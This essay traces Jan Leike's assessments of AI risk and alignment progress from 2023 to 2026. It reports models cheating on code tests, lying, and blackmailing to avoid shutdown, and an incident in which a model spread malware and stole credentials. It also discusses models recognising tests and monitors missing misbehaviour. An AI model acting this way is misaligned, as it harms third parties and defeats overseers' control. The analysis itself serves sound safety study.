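Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment has a 70% chance of succeeding, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it succeeds and 60% if it fails. The total chance of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. Someone with these estimates could truthfully say both that alignment will probably work and that AI has a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe.

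Replacing the invented 70% with Leike's own 85%, and leaving the other two numbers unchanged, lowers the total to 17.5%. For the total to reach 90%, the chance of catastrophe after *successful* alignment would have to be about 88%, even if failed alignment always led to catastrophe. Leike took the other dangers seriously, but nothing he said in either interview suggests that he thought they were anywhere near that likely. The 90% makes more sense as Wiblin's number than as an estimate Leike would have defended.

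## Has his assessment changed since 2023?

Leike sounded more worried in May 2024 than he had in the 2023 interviews, and more hopeful in January 2026. He put no probability on catastrophe either time.

### The resignation thread

Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a thread on X on 17 May 2024. He called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and wrote that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time before the dispute reached a breaking point. His best-known line, quoted in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*, was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

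Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment, and he was concerned that it wasn't on course to get these right. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A Lawfare commentary contrasted this with OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, and concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously and that Leike had "said as much". That is a fair reading of his thread, in which he also wrote that it was long past time to get serious about the implications of artificial general intelligence.

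But the thread criticizes one company, OpenAI. Leike had already written in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so calling the work dangerous was not new. Since then, he had learned how OpenAI treated his team. His 2023 plan relied on a company choosing to give alignment research enough chips, and according to the thread, OpenAI often didn't. This should have lowered his estimate of the plan's chances there. It is weaker evidence about the plan's chances elsewhere, and he joined Anthropic the same month.

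### Nervous in early 2025, hopeful by January 2026

Leike's next detailed assessment was *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". In it he admits that about a year earlier he had been getting "pretty nervous".

AI companies were then greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks such as fixing code. Alignment researchers had long feared that a model trained this way might learn to pursue its own goals and deceive people in the process. The first results were worrying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most models of that generation would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, although Anthropic fixed most of this before release. Leike wrote a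 memo to colleagues at Anthropic about his worries. In January 2026 he said that the memo "didn't age well". The memo was internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave any odds of catastrophe.

He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing, which he calls "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment available. It involves three models:

1. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate. For example, the target might be working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or facing a shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people.
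2. The auditing model plays out the scenario with the target, the model under test, and tries to get it to misbehave.
3. A separate model reads the resulting transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

Leike reported that, by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as aligned as Opus 4.5. He added that other tests and users' impressions were consistent with these results.

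Leike was most impressed by how little work the improvement took. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people, Anthropic added some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. Such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. In a footnote he points out that this ease has a drawback, because it would also be "pretty easy" to make an equally capable evil version of Claude.

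### The part he still calls unsolved

Leike wrote that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. They rely on this when they write training data, check transcripts and decide whether a test is any good. Once models do work that people can't follow, improving alignment would be like raising a score on a test you can't see and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

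He also acknowledged that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks without a clear way of grading the answer, and hadn't made much progress. Nobody really knew why, but the team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had graded answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

This could be a serious setback, because alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. Leike argues that researchers can turn much of it into tasks that can be scored. One such score, for a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor, is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 81% after learning from the supervisor's flawed answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points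 between them, or 70%. An automated researcher could try thousands of ideas for raising that score without needing good judgement about which ones look promising.

For work that still depends on judgement, he suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many things and having them repeat the most interesting experiments. He also thinks partial automation would help a lot, because his team spent only a small fraction of its time on decisions of taste. By then Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

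### Why this isn't a revised p(doom)

Leike wrote, "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment," but added that he was wary of too much optimism. He wrote that with recursive self-improvement under way, there "might not" be much time to work out how to align superintelligence.

These two developments push the risk in opposite directions. Suppose someone raises the chance that alignment is solvable with enough time from 80% to 90%, but lowers the chance of having enough time from 90% to 70%. The chance of solving it in time falls from 72% to 63%, so this person should be more worried about catastrophe despite being more optimistic about alignment. Leike gives neither number, so readers can't calculate which way his overall estimate moved. He also says little in the post about the other dangers he listed in 2023, apart from the footnote about an evil Claude.

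*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, makes a similar distinction. It says that more capable models have also been more aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article also quotes Leike, who then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, but he offered no figure.

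### What if every automated researcher makes the same mistake?

One reader replied to Leike's post that he had overlooked a problem with automated research. Human scientists don't all have good judgement, but they work in separate groups, make different mistakes, and find the mistakes in each other's work. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may share blind spots.

If a checker misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, three independent checkers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the three always make the same mistakes, they would all miss it 20% of the time, no better than one checker. Leike's idea of repeating interesting experiments many times would catch random errors, but not an error of judgement that every copy shares.

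The reader also argued that you can't separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check only those. A model writing a new program makes dozens of these judgements, such as which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention. As models surpass human ability, there will be fewer good human examples to train that judgement on.

I think this is the best objection to the post, although the errors needn't be perfectly correlated. A lab could use other companies' models as checkers, and people can still read a sample of the work. Evidence from later in 2026 also suggests that copies of a model can disagree when they see different information.

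### Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's at Anthropic, agrees with him about current language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger called most of them "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He published the essay on 27 November 2025, before Leike's post, and thanked Leike among many others for discussions and comments. Leike therefore probably knew these arguments when he wrote his post, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that he agreed with them.

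Hubinger mainly argues that researchers have so far solved only the easy versions of the problems. They have been able to spot misaligned models, for instance because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. More capable models may hide those intentions better. He is most concerned about training models on long tasks in the real world. A model that learns to run a profitable business, for example, gets its rewards partly by gathering resources and influence, and might come to pursue these for their own sake. Since companies had done little of this training by then, the good results from 2025 are weak evidence about its effects.

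He supports Leike's plan to use AI for alignment research, but thinks people also need to work on the hard parts themselves. One of his worries is that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could sabotage the work by making the successor loyal to the older model, leaving any takeover to a later, more capable system.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left alignment work because he thought current methods would be enough, replied that developers can fail many times and learn from it. Leike's hope of improving safeguards "incrementally with our models" relies on much the same idea. This is a good argument for failures that people notice, but sabotage is a harder case because developers can't learn from a failure they don't notice.

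In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a post that gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

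Hubinger and Leike may disagree only about what counts as a plan, although this sounds like a flat contradiction of Leike's January post. Leike plans to build a researcher that can find the solution, and he also says that nobody has the solution yet. They do seem to differ in how much they expect from that researcher. Leike hasn't adopted Hubinger's estimate.

### The incidents of 2026

Leike's optimism rested largely on tests, and in 2026 several models that had been tested behaved badly outside those tests. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

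In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, but signing up for one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. After that failed, it used a free email service and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

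Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and gave it stronger signs that the systems were real. It became more willing to admit that it might do harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

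These findings don't refute Leike's January report that a particular group of behaviours had almost disappeared, because this was a different fault. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. But its pre-release auditing "did not warn" it of misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Auditing can only find problems in the kinds of situations somebody thinks to try. Something similar had happened with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that the most worrying behaviour of the model's early versions emerged only when Anthropic's staff used them.

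The assessment is also relevant to the reader's objection about shared mistakes. Anthropic found in tests that AI monitors reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. But other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same computer output without the earlier transcript. So at least part of the shared error came from reading the same bad argument, and a lab can avoid that by withholding the argument from some of its checkers.

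In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30% of cases across a set of similar tests. The lower rate supports Leike's view that developers can reduce misbehaviour once they know about it, although 30% is still high.

### Models that suspect a test

Another possible reason for the improvement is that newer models may be better at recognising tests. In separate exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that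 Anthropic and the institute agreed that later models behaved better but disagreed about whether training or awareness of the test was responsible.

Leike had considered this problem in January. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* pointed out that Sonnet 4.5, the first model in his upward trend, was also far better than its predecessors at noticing tests, which made it hard to tell whether it was aligned or behaving well because it noticed the tests. Leike's evidence came from Opus 4.5. Anthropic had found and removed a set of training data that made the model suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. If suspicion had been the main cause of good behaviour, reducing it should have made the model behave worse. He concluded that test awareness played a fairly minor role, at least in Anthropic's models.

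The institute's own testing partly supports him. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a drop in mentions is weak evidence of a drop in recognition. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

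By December the problem had grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), warns that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

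If a model suspects a test 96% of the time, even a perfect result shows little about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it never suspects a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below about 0.3%. If it suspects 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they are consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. The model may well behave the same either way, as Leike's evidence from Opus 4.5 suggests, but Opus 4.5 was released a year earlier.
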